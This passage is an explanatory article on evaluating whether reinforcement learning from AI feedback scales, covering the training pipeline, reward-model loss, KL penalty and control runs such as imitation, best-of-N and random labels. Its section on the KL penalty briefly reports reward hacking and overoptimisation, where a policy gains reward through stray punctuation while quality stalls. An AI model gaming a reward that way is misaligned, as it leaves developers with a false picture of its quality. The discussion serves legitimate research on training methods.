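# How to evaluate whether reinforcement learning from AI feedback scales

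## How training on AI feedback works

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model on the judgements of another. The judging model, called the labeller, follows instructions for comparing texts and marks the better response in each pair. The model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write the kind of responses the labeller prefers. RLAIF is adapted from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make the comparisons, and keeps nearly all of its training process.

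Human comparisons are the slow and expensive part of RLHF, because somebody has to read a prompt and two responses for every label. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much AI labelling saves on summaries of Reddit posts. At 2023 prices, a human comparison cost about 67 cents, based on an annotation service's rate of roughly 11 cents per 50 words and a length of 304 words for a post with its two summaries. An AI comparison cost about 6 cents, for two queries to OpenAI's GPT-4 with some 830 tokens in and 61 out (a token is a word or a piece of one). The human dataset for this task holds 92,000 comparisons, which would cost about 62,000 dollars to label with people and 5,500 with the model. These prices are out of date, and the estimate was rough even then, since it leaves out the cost of training the annotators and setting up the AI labelling. Still, a developer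 who can buy ten times as many labels for the same money will want to know whether the extra labels help.

### Fine-tuning and sampling

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from an enormous body of writing to continue text but not to follow instructions reliably. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers train the model further because good example responses are costly to write and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to copy. Comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

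Next, developers draw two responses to each prompt. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Both responses usually come from the fine-tuned model, though developers sometimes include responses from other models.

In a representative example from Lee and colleagues' paper, the task is to summarise a Reddit post. The user adopted two kittens that had caught a parasite in the agency's foster home, and asks whether there is a legal right to get the adoption fee back. The agency had disclaimed any liability for vet bills. One candidate summary is fairly long. It mentions the disclaimer, adds that the kittens were diagnosed with Giardia two days after the adoption, and includes the user's question about how to recover the fee. The other is short and mentions only the parasite and the user's question about whether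 the agency will reimburse them.

### Labelling the pair

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, as the labeller, with no special training for the task. Its prompt contained instructions for judging a summary, sometimes a few worked examples, then the post with its two summaries, and finally the line "Preferred Summary=" for the model to complete. The researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. The result is a soft label, which records how strongly the labeller prefers one summary as well as which one it prefers.

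Suppose the labeller gives "1" a probability of 0.8 when the long summary comes first. (The summaries are real, but the numbers are invented.) Language models tend to favour one position regardless of the text in it, so the researchers ran every pair again in reverse order. If the long summary gets 0.6 in second place, its average is 0.7, and the soft label for the pair is 0.7 to 0.3. A hard label would record only that the long summary was preferred.

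The researchers also tried having the labeller write out its reasoning first (chain of thought), then read the probabilities from a prompt that included the reasoning. For the kittens, the labeller's reasoning favoured the long summary as coherent, accurate and good in coverage. Yet Lee and colleagues describe that summary's Giardia detail as a hallucination, meaning the post doesn't support it. When they sampled the reasoning with more randomness, it favoured the short summary instead, but attributed the Giardia diagnosis to it, though only the long one mentions the diagnosis. A label can therefore be wrong, and no later step of the pipeline checks it against the post.

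### Fitting the reward model

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates many new, unlabelled responses, and a reward model scores them. Developers usually make the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Lee and colleagues labelled responses with the largest PaLM 2 model and built the reward model from the smallest, so this step also trained a small model to reproduce the preferences of a large one.

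The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality score and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. With soft labels, training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,p\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big) + (1-p)\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_2)-r_\phi(x,y_1)\big)\Big]$$

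Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses. The reward model gives a response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ are the parameters that training adjusts. The soft label $p$ is the labeller's probability that $y_1$ is better. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labelled pairs. With a hard label for $y_1$, $p$ equals 1 and the second term drops out, which leaves the loss used in ordinary RLHF.

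In the kitten example, $p$ is 0.7 with the long summary as $y_1$. If a reward model scores the two summaries equally, it implies even odds, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the long summary's score rises above the other's, reaching a minimum of 0.61 at a gap of about 0.85, where $\sigma$ of the gap is 0.7. At a gap of 2, the loss is back up to 0.73. With a hard label, the loss on the pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*, got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspected this was because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated (when it put 0.7 on an option, that option was right about 70% of the time).

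The loss depends only on differences between scores. Liu and colleagues point out that adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing raw scores from two separately fitted reward models can't show which policy is better.

A reward model is useful even before any reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, a developer draws N responses to a prompt from the fine-tuned model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. If N is 16, for example, the developer keeps one of sixteen summaries of the kitten post. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but requires N times as much generation for every prompt. Raising N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, good or bad, so best-of-N gives a preview of what training against that reward model would encourage, using fairly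 little compute.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The last training step changes the policy itself. It begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model and learns to maximise

$$J(\theta)=(1-\beta)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy writes the response. The first term is the average score of those responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from that copy. To compute it, take the responses the policy now writes, ask how many times likelier each has become than it was under the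 fine-tuned model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the price of moving away. Lee and colleagues used 0.05.

The policy reads the kitten post and writes a new summary, token by token. The reward model scores the summary once, at the end. A second network estimates what score to expect. The update makes the tokens in that summary more likely if the actual score is above the estimate, and less likely if it is below. This algorithm is REINFORCE with a baseline, where the baseline is the estimated score. Many other projects use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far a single update can change the policy.

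The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, and it is less accurate on text unlike its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce text that scores highly but reads badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Even with the penalty, Lee and colleagues' summaries often ended in stray full stops or spaces, possibly because of reward hacking, and the researchers removed these before people saw the summaries. With further optimisation, the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

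A $\beta$ of 0.05 slows the policy's shift toward the long kitten summary but doesn't stop it. A summary that has become ten times likelier than it was under the fine-tuned model adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to the average, for a penalty of about 0.12. A hundredfold increase gives a penalty of about 0.23. Preferring the long summary to the short one adds 0.95 times 0.85, or 0.81, to the reward term. At the exact maximum of the formula, the odds of the long summary against the short one would be about ten million times what they were at the start. No practical run reaches that maximum, but the arithmetic shows how much depends on $\beta$ and on when training stops.

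### Scoring without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also tested a shorter route, direct RLAIF, in which the labeller scores each response while the policy trains. There are no pairs to label and no reward model to fit. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers again read probabilities instead of a single answer:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

where $P(i\mid y,x)$ is the probability that the labeller gives response $y$ the score $i$. If the labeller puts 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8 for a kitten summary, $s$ is 7.1. The researchers then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1 and used it where the reward model's score would have gone.

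Direct scoring avoids a weakness of the standard pipeline, where the reward model is trained on responses that earlier models wrote. As the policy changes, its responses look less and less like those, and the reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call stale. A developer can periodically collect new labels and refit it, but this takes time. Direct scoring removes the need for refitting, though the labeller's own mistakes remain. It also requires running the labeller on every response the policy writes during training, so Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 to save compute. Even a very large labeller can be practical in the standard pipeline, because it runs only once over a fixed set of pairs.

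Both routes are called RLAIF, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) defines the term to cover both. A common current form of the direct route replaces the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. In the version *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the rubric for the kitten post gives 2 points for saying that the kittens are ill, 2 for asking about repayment and 1 for mentioning the disclaimer, and subtracts 2 for a detail the post doesn't support. The long summary meets all four criteria, including the one that subtracts points, and gets 3 out of 5. The short one leaves out the disclaimer but has no unsupported detail, so it gets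 4 out of 5 and scores higher, provided the judge notices that the post doesn't support the long summary's mention of Giardia.

### Origin and current use

The method and the name RLAIF come from Constitutional AI, a paper that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022. To train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm, Bai and colleagues wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own responses to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. In the second, an AI labeller chose between two responses according to a principle drawn at random from sixteen, and the researchers then trained a reward model and applied reinforcement learning as described above. They trained the reward model on 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons, all about harmlessness, and 135,296 human-labelled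 comparisons about helpfulness.

Laboratories have since continued to use AI feedback but have changed how they apply it. In 2025 Anthropic listed Constitutional AI alongside human feedback among the techniques used to train Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In January 2026 it wrote that Claude generates synthetic data for training later versions, including rankings of possible responses. People are still involved, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who do preference selection. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers had a GPT model judge pairs of responses and then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

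Other developers let the policy judge its own work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI does this in Kimi K2 for tasks with no automatic check, such as writing a research report. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping reward models that output a single number. Instead, the policy evaluates responses against rubrics, reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing, and a small set of human annotations suffices. Because the labeller and the policy then change together, it is hard to tell how much a better labeller contributed. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code, developers can do without a judge. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits essentially all of that model's gains from this phase of training to better and more plentiful synthetic data and practice environments, centred on checkable tasks.

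### From labeller to evaluator

An AI labeller compares responses, a reward model generalises from those comparisons, and the policy learns to raise the reward. A person or another model then evaluates the finished policy. For this evaluation, Lee and colleagues had three people rank each set of responses. Direct RLAIF removes the reward model but keeps the other steps.

An improvement at one stage of training may not carry over to the next. When Lee and colleagues gave the labeller a more detailed prompt with chain of thought, its agreement rate, the share of pairs on which it picks the same response as a person, rose from 76.1% to 78.0%. But the reward model trained on the new labels was worse at predicting human preferences on held-out pairs, with an accuracy of 74.2% compared with 77.9% for the model trained on the old labels. After reinforcement learning, people still preferred the new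 policy's summaries to the old policy's 59% of the time (55% after correcting for length). A team that evaluated only the reward models would have chosen the prompt that led to the less preferred summaries. This result compares only two policies, and Lee and colleagues call for more experiments before generalising from it.

*Olmo 3* reports that using better models to write the responses for preference pairs did not, at first, improve the trained policy over the old data. The policy improved once its developers built the pairs to have a wide difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses.

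## Stating the scaling claim and choosing the comparison runs

Researchers who write that RLAIF scales may mean any of four things:

- Parity: at one setting, AI labels train a policy about as good as human labels do.
- Improvement: the policy gets better as one quantity, such as the number of labels, increases.
- Predictability: the improvement follows a curve, so small runs forecast larger ones.
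- Advantage: the increase buys more quality than the same money or compute would buy if spent another way.

The literature often conflates different meanings of scaling. Lee and colleagues put "Scaling" in their title, but their main result is that RLAIF performs comparably to RLHF on summarisation and two dialogue tasks. Liu and colleagues describe that work as matching RLHF "while scaling much more cheaply", which is a claim about price. Showing whether more labels improve the policy requires runs with different numbers of labels.

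### Why parity says nothing about the slope

Suppose a trained policy's error has one part that shrinks as labels accumulate and another that stays. Random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs. A consistent leaning, such as a taste for long summaries, doesn't. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* is one of several reviews to describe human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse; *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) is its full title. With invented numbers, and $n$ counting labels in thousands, the two errors might be

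$$E_{\text{human}}(n)=\frac{100}{n},\qquad E_{\text{AI}}(n)=2+\frac{20}{n}.$$

With 10,000 labels, the error is 10 for human feedback and 4 for AI feedback. With 40,000, it is 2.5 for both, so a study of that size would find no difference. With 400,000, the error falls to 0.25 for human feedback but only to 2.05 for AI feedback. Swapping the two formulas would leave the result at 40,000 labels unchanged, but AI feedback would then keep improving while human feedback leveled off.

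### What evidence each claim needs

To show parity between AI and human feedback, researchers need two runs that differ only in who labelled the pairs. They also need to choose beforehand the margin within which they will call the policies equal. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because if people truly preferred one policy 53% of the time, a test on 800 prompts would miss it more often than not.

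A claim that performance improves with scale needs results from at least three settings, preferably spaced by a constant factor (5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 labels, say). With only two, a steady rise looks the same as one that levelled off halfway. Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds, because chance alone makes some policies better than others. The claim then covers only the tested range.

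Predictability is stricter. Researchers fit a curve to the smaller runs, write down a forecast for the largest and only then train it.

Showing an advantage also requires running the alternative at every budget. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, offer a good model. They divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between supervised fine-tuning and preference data in five proportions, on four tasks, in more than 1,000 training runs. Below 1,000 examples, using all of them for fine-tuning worked best. With larger budgets, the best mix shifted towards preference data, so a study at a single budget could have favoured either method. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for fine-tuning did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for it. Some of the preference labels came from people, so this isn't a test of RLAIF itself, but the same design can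 be used for RLAIF.

The unit of the budget also matters. These budgets counted examples, as if a written response and a preference label cost the same. In the synthetic mathematics data that Raghavendra and colleagues made with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a response cost 0.23 cents and a preference label 0.11 cents. A preference label can also cost more than a response, because the labeller has to read two responses before choosing one.

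### Choosing a scaling axis

A scaling study should change one quantity, the scaling axis, and hold the others fixed. This is hard because many quantities change together by default.

| Scaling axis | Hold fixed | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | Labeller, labelling prompt, source of responses, policy, training steps | The larger dataset also brings longer training |
| Number of distinct prompts | Total labels, labeller, policy | The added prompts happen to resemble the test prompts |
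| Labeller strength | Response pairs, labelling prompt, teacher | The stronger model also writes some of the responses |
| Compute per label, such as longer reasoning | Labeller, response pairs | Nobody checks what the same compute would buy in extra labels |
| Reward-model size | Labels, policy, KL penalty | One skill improves and the study reports a general gain |
| Policy size | Labels, reward model, fine-tuning data | Larger policies score higher before any feedback |
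| Reinforcement learning compute | Reward model, prompts, KL penalty | The study tracks only the proxy reward |
| Rounds of relabelling | Total labels, total training steps | Every round also adds labels |

Training on more labels for one pass also means more updates. With 64 pairs per update, one pass through 10,000 pairs takes about 156 updates, and one pass through 80,000 takes 1,250. If the policy trained on 80,000 pairs is better, the cause could be the new labels or the extra updates. Training another policy on the 10,000 pairs for eight passes helps to separate these causes, because it also takes 1,250 updates. If that policy performs as well as the one trained on 80,000, the new labels contributed little.

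A similar problem arises when a team tests a stronger labeller, because it often uses the new model to write responses too. The choice of teacher (the model that writes the examples for fine-tuning) can matter a great deal, and a stronger teacher isn't always better. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that its small open models got better results in pretraining when they learned from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the larger and much stronger Mistral Medium 3. After pretraining, though, the models did benefit from a more capable teacher.

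The choice of metric can also decide the result. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the preference data, the training algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. Larger reward models raised mathematics scores by up to 5% but had little effect on other scores. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Whether a larger reward model appeared to help would therefore have depended on whether a team tested mathematics or only chat.

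### Four comparison runs

A rising curve still leaves open what caused the rise. Four additional runs test the most likely alternatives to "the AI labels did it".

| Comparison run | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on responses the labeller writes itself | The policy gained from access to a stronger model, and imitation would have served as well |
| Human labels on the same pairs | The RLAIF and RLHF policies differ because of their prompts or responses |
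| Best-of-N from the starting model, at equal compute | The starting model could already write such responses, and selection would have found them |
| Random or shuffled labels | The training procedure raises the score whatever the labels are |

One comparison at one setting is not enough to support a claim about improvement. If imitation wins with 5,000 prompts, RLAIF may still overtake it at 50,000, so evaluators should run the most important comparison at least at both ends of the range.

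### Imitating the labeller

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) made the imitation comparison in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, and their result is still the most serious challenge to claims about RLAIF. They noticed that popular open-source projects usually took fine-tuning responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. An improvement after the feedback stage might therefore come from the switch to a stronger model, which could have written the fine-tuning responses instead.

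The experiments used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude served as the teacher, and GPT-4 or Claude as the labeller. The policies were open models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

The feedback pipeline used 10% of the prompts for fine-tuning and the other 90% for AI feedback. For each feedback prompt, the researchers paired a response from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned policy, because this produced better models than drawing both from the policy. The labeller chose between the two responses, and the researchers trained the policy on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The comparison runs used only fine-tuning, on all the prompts.

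The researchers scored the results with AlpacaEval, a test of 805 instructions. An evaluator compares each of the policy's responses with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. The labeller also served as the evaluator, using the same prompt.

Adding AI feedback after imitation of GPT-3.5 often raised the win rate by more than ten points, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4 feedback. But for every policy, imitating GPT-4 with no feedback stage did at least as well as imitating GPT-3.5 and then adding GPT-4 feedback. The pattern was the same with Claude. When Sharma and colleagues used the same strong model as both teacher and labeller, the feedback stage added little or nothing beyond imitation.

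They also tested whether Llama 7B gained so little because its own responses made poor training pairs, by swapping the preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% with pairs built from its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Changing the data moved the win rate by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference if the two tests are treated as independent, while changing the policy moved it by 23.5 points. A flat curve in a study of label number or quality may therefore be due to the policy rather than the labels.

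### Why imitation might win

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions, ranked by their true reward. A strong teacher mostly chooses actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For the other, the researchers drew 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, labelled them with the true reward, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model and calculated the best policy exactly:

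$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{student}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(a)/\beta\big),\qquad \beta=0.1.$$

Here $r_\phi(a)$ is the learned reward for action $a$. Feedback improved the student, but imitation gave the higher average reward. The student hardly ever tried the best actions, so the labels contained almost no information about them, even though every label followed the true reward. Lowering $\beta$ would push the policy further from the student, but the policy would also exploit errors in the learned reward. If the student had sometimes tried actions above the 80th percentile, feedback could have given the higher average reward.

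This explains only part of the experiment. In the toy problem both actions come from the student, while every real pair included a response from the teacher. When GPT-4 was both teacher and labeller, every pair therefore included a GPT-4 response, yet feedback still added almost nothing. A more likely reason is that GPT-4 usually preferred its own response to the small model's, so the labels mostly reinforced what the small model had already learned by imitation. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this.

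### How far the result reaches

The main experiments used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs without sampling new responses during training. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues also tried PPO with a reward model on Mistral 7B. Their best PPO run gained 3.4 points over the model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 responses, compared with 14.4 for DPO and about 20 for imitating GPT-4. They suspect their limited compute hurt PPO's performance, so this is weak evidence against online reinforcement learning.

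Using GPT-4 as both labeller and evaluator could have biased the comparison in either direction. It should have favoured feedback, which trained the policy towards the preferences that the test measured. But a GPT-4 evaluator might also favour writing that sounds like GPT-4, which would help imitation. An independent evaluator, human or AI, would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

Nor did the two methods receive equal amounts of information. Imitation got a full GPT-4 response for every prompt, while feedback got one choice between two existing responses. That is a fair comparison for a developer who can buy either, which is the point of the advantage claim. It doesn't show that preference labels are uninformative. And the study compares the methods at one dataset size, so it can't show which improves faster. (The researchers did vary the amount of imitation data for Llama 7B,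 and found that the win rate rose quickly and was nearly flat after the first 10% of prompts.)

In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains "virtually entirely" to the weak teacher, but in their conclusion they write only that the gains "might be an artifact" of the mismatch. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. They also warn against applying the result to human feedback, since people often find it easier to recognise a good response than to write one.

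### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a reply. It covers the opposite situation, where the available responses are worse than what the policy can already write. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-labelled pairs, and removed the responses written by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They then trained two Llama models on the rest, either by imitating the preferred responses or by applying DPO to the pairs.

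Imitation lowered the average score across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 57.8 to 54.0 for Llama 3.2 3B. DPO on the same data raised the averages to 64.5 and 59.0, respectively. Geng and colleagues conclude that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is as good as the policy's own responses.

A small experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1.

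Together, the two papers suggest that imitation is hard to beat when a much stronger teacher is available, and that preference training is more useful when there isn't one, as when a laboratory is training its best model. However, the gains that Geng and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks are small, and they don't show how much more a model would improve if preference training used more data.

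Geng and colleagues also raise a new problem for RLAIF, which is that an AI judge may add little over a simple labelling rule. Tülu 3's developers had spent about $10,000 on GPT-4o's judgements of responses from strong models. Geng and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned 8B model and the same prompts, but instead of using a judge, they always preferred a 3B model's response to that of a 1.5B model from the same family. The resulting policy matched Tülu 3, an open model, across 11 benchmarks. The experiment changed both the responses and the labelling method, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4o's labels were useless on the original pairs. But an RLAIF study whose pairs come from models of different sizes should include "prefer the larger model" as a cheap fifth comparison run.

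*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares imitation of a teacher's correct mathematical solutions with DPO that contrasts correct and incorrect ones. DPO matched or beat imitation for most student models. It failed for Gemma 2 2B, one of the students that initially assigned the lowest probability to the teacher's solutions, but such students did better when a round of imitation came before DPO. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same problem when they applied DPO directly to a pretrained model. Allocating less than 10% of the budget to fine-tuning before DPO improved results on analytical benchmarks by 15 to 20%. Researchers who skip this stage may blame the labels for poor results caused by the starting model.

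*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) reports that, on four benchmarks, small models learned more from a teacher's probabilities over possible rankings than from ordinary imitation. However, *Ministral 3* reports that students always did substantially better imitating a preference-trained teacher than one that had only been fine-tuned, and that the gain remained after the students' own preference training. Imitation can therefore pass on some of what the teacher learned from preference training. The imitation run should use the final version of the labeller as its teacher, or it will be too easy to beat.

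None of these experiments repeats the design of Sharma and colleagues with current models and an independent evaluator. Doing so would be fairly cheap, and a claim that RLAIF has an advantage is incomplete without it.

### Human labels on the same pairs

Comparing an RLAIF model with an existing RLHF model reveals little about the effect of the labels, because the two models probably learned from different prompts and responses. Evaluators can isolate that effect by having people label the same pairs and repeating the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

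The comparison doesn't need human labels on every pair. With 80,000 AI-labelled pairs, a team could have people label a random 20,000, then train one policy on AI labels and one on human labels for 5,000 of those pairs, and do the same for all 20,000. The change in the gap between the AI-trained and human-trained policies would give a first indication of whether their scaling curves are converging or separating. A single comparison at 20,000 would need just as many human labels but would show only whether the policies perform equally well at that size.

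### Best-of-N from the starting model

Reinforcement learning makes some responses more likely, but the starting model may already have been able to write them. If best-of-N sampling from the starting model does as well as the trained policy, training has saved inference compute, which can still be worthwhile, but it hasn't produced anything new.

Whether training and best-of-16 sampling use equal compute depends on how much people will use the model. Suppose training takes as much compute as generating three million responses. Best-of-16 needs 15 extra responses per prompt, so the two use the same amount of compute after 200,000 prompts, ignoring scoring. Best-of-16 uses less total compute than the trained policy below that number and more above it. A study should state the number of prompts it assumes.

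In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a related check in mathematics, where a program can recognise a correct answer. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts by the starting model was right, which is equivalent to best-of-16 with a perfect judge, and treated the result as a plausible ceiling for that model. They also tested the starting model without the chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a prompt. Removing it greatly improved the scores of the pretrained Qwen2.5 models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score it could already get without the template.

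Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize several papers for using starting scores that were too low. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. So researchers should give the starting model the best prompt they can find before measuring a slope.

### Random and shuffled labels

In the last control, the researchers choose the preferred response in each pair at random, then fit a new reward model and train the policy with everything else unchanged. If the policy still improves, the original labels can't be the reason for that improvement.

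This matters because random rewards have produced large gains. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. By simple subtraction, only 7.7 of those 29.1 points depended on the reward being right. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer key raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

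These were program-checked tasks and not AI preferences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to RLAIF. The warning does.

Most of the flawed rewards that Shao and colleagues tested improved Qwen2.5 models, but Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models barely improved or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the flawed rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. They recommend testing any new reward on several model families.

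Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help at all. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that caps how much one update can multiply a token's probability. With a 20% cap, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Behaviors that are already common can therefore become more common even under random rewards. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code while reasoning, and its answers tended to be correct when it did. The share of its responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

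Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, correct rewards reliably improved performance but random rewards did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, and derived a bound suggesting that clipping supplies no useful learning signal by itself. They argue that a stronger model writes fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance, so noise harms it less. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm.

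The most informative follow-up, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compared two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model: one from the end of pretraining, and one trained on 5 billion more tokens from a mixture richer in high-quality and task-focused text. The study trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The effect of random rewards can therefore differ within a model family, so the control has to start from the same checkpoint as the main run.

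Results varied widely between runs. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. A single seed could therefore make random labels seem to produce a large gain or almost none. Mao and colleagues also replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the gain, because the prompts no longer contained any questions.

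### Making the control fully random

A control with partly scrambled labels can be misleading, because training tolerates a surprising amount of random error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and summarise the effect with

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-},$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong responses that receive a reward and $\rho^{-}$ the share of correct ones that don't. The useful signal shrinks in proportion to $J$ and vanishes at zero. In one study they cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. At 50% it learned nothing. Llama 3.1 8B was much more fragile and collapsed at 30%.

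Preference training on fixed pairs seems more sensitive to label errors. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with DPO on clean UltraFeedback labels wins 50.0% of comparisons against a reference also trained on clean labels. Its win rate falls steadily as the share of flipped labels grows, to 34.5% at the highest level tested. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) rightly distinguishes flipping 10% or 30% of labels, which tests robustness to mistakes, from flipping each label with probability one half, which removes the signal.

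Shuffling existing labels can preserve information that replacing them with coin flips would remove. Suppose each pair contains one response from a teacher and one from the policy, and the labeller prefers the teacher's 90% of the time. If researchers shuffle these labels among the pairs, the new labels still favour the teacher's response in 90% of them, and about 82% of pairs keep their original label. The policy can therefore still learn to write like the teacher.

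Both controls are worth running. If the policy improves with shuffled labels but not with coin flips, the gain came from information about which model wrote each response, and a better labeller would add little. Setting every soft label to 0.5 cannot replace either control, because the reward model would then learn to score all responses equally, leaving the policy no reward differences to learn from.

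## Measuring how well the AI labeller agrees with people

Random-label controls show whether the labels matter. How closely the labels match human preferences is a separate measurement, and a cheap one, since it needs no training run. Lee and colleagues define the agreement rate as

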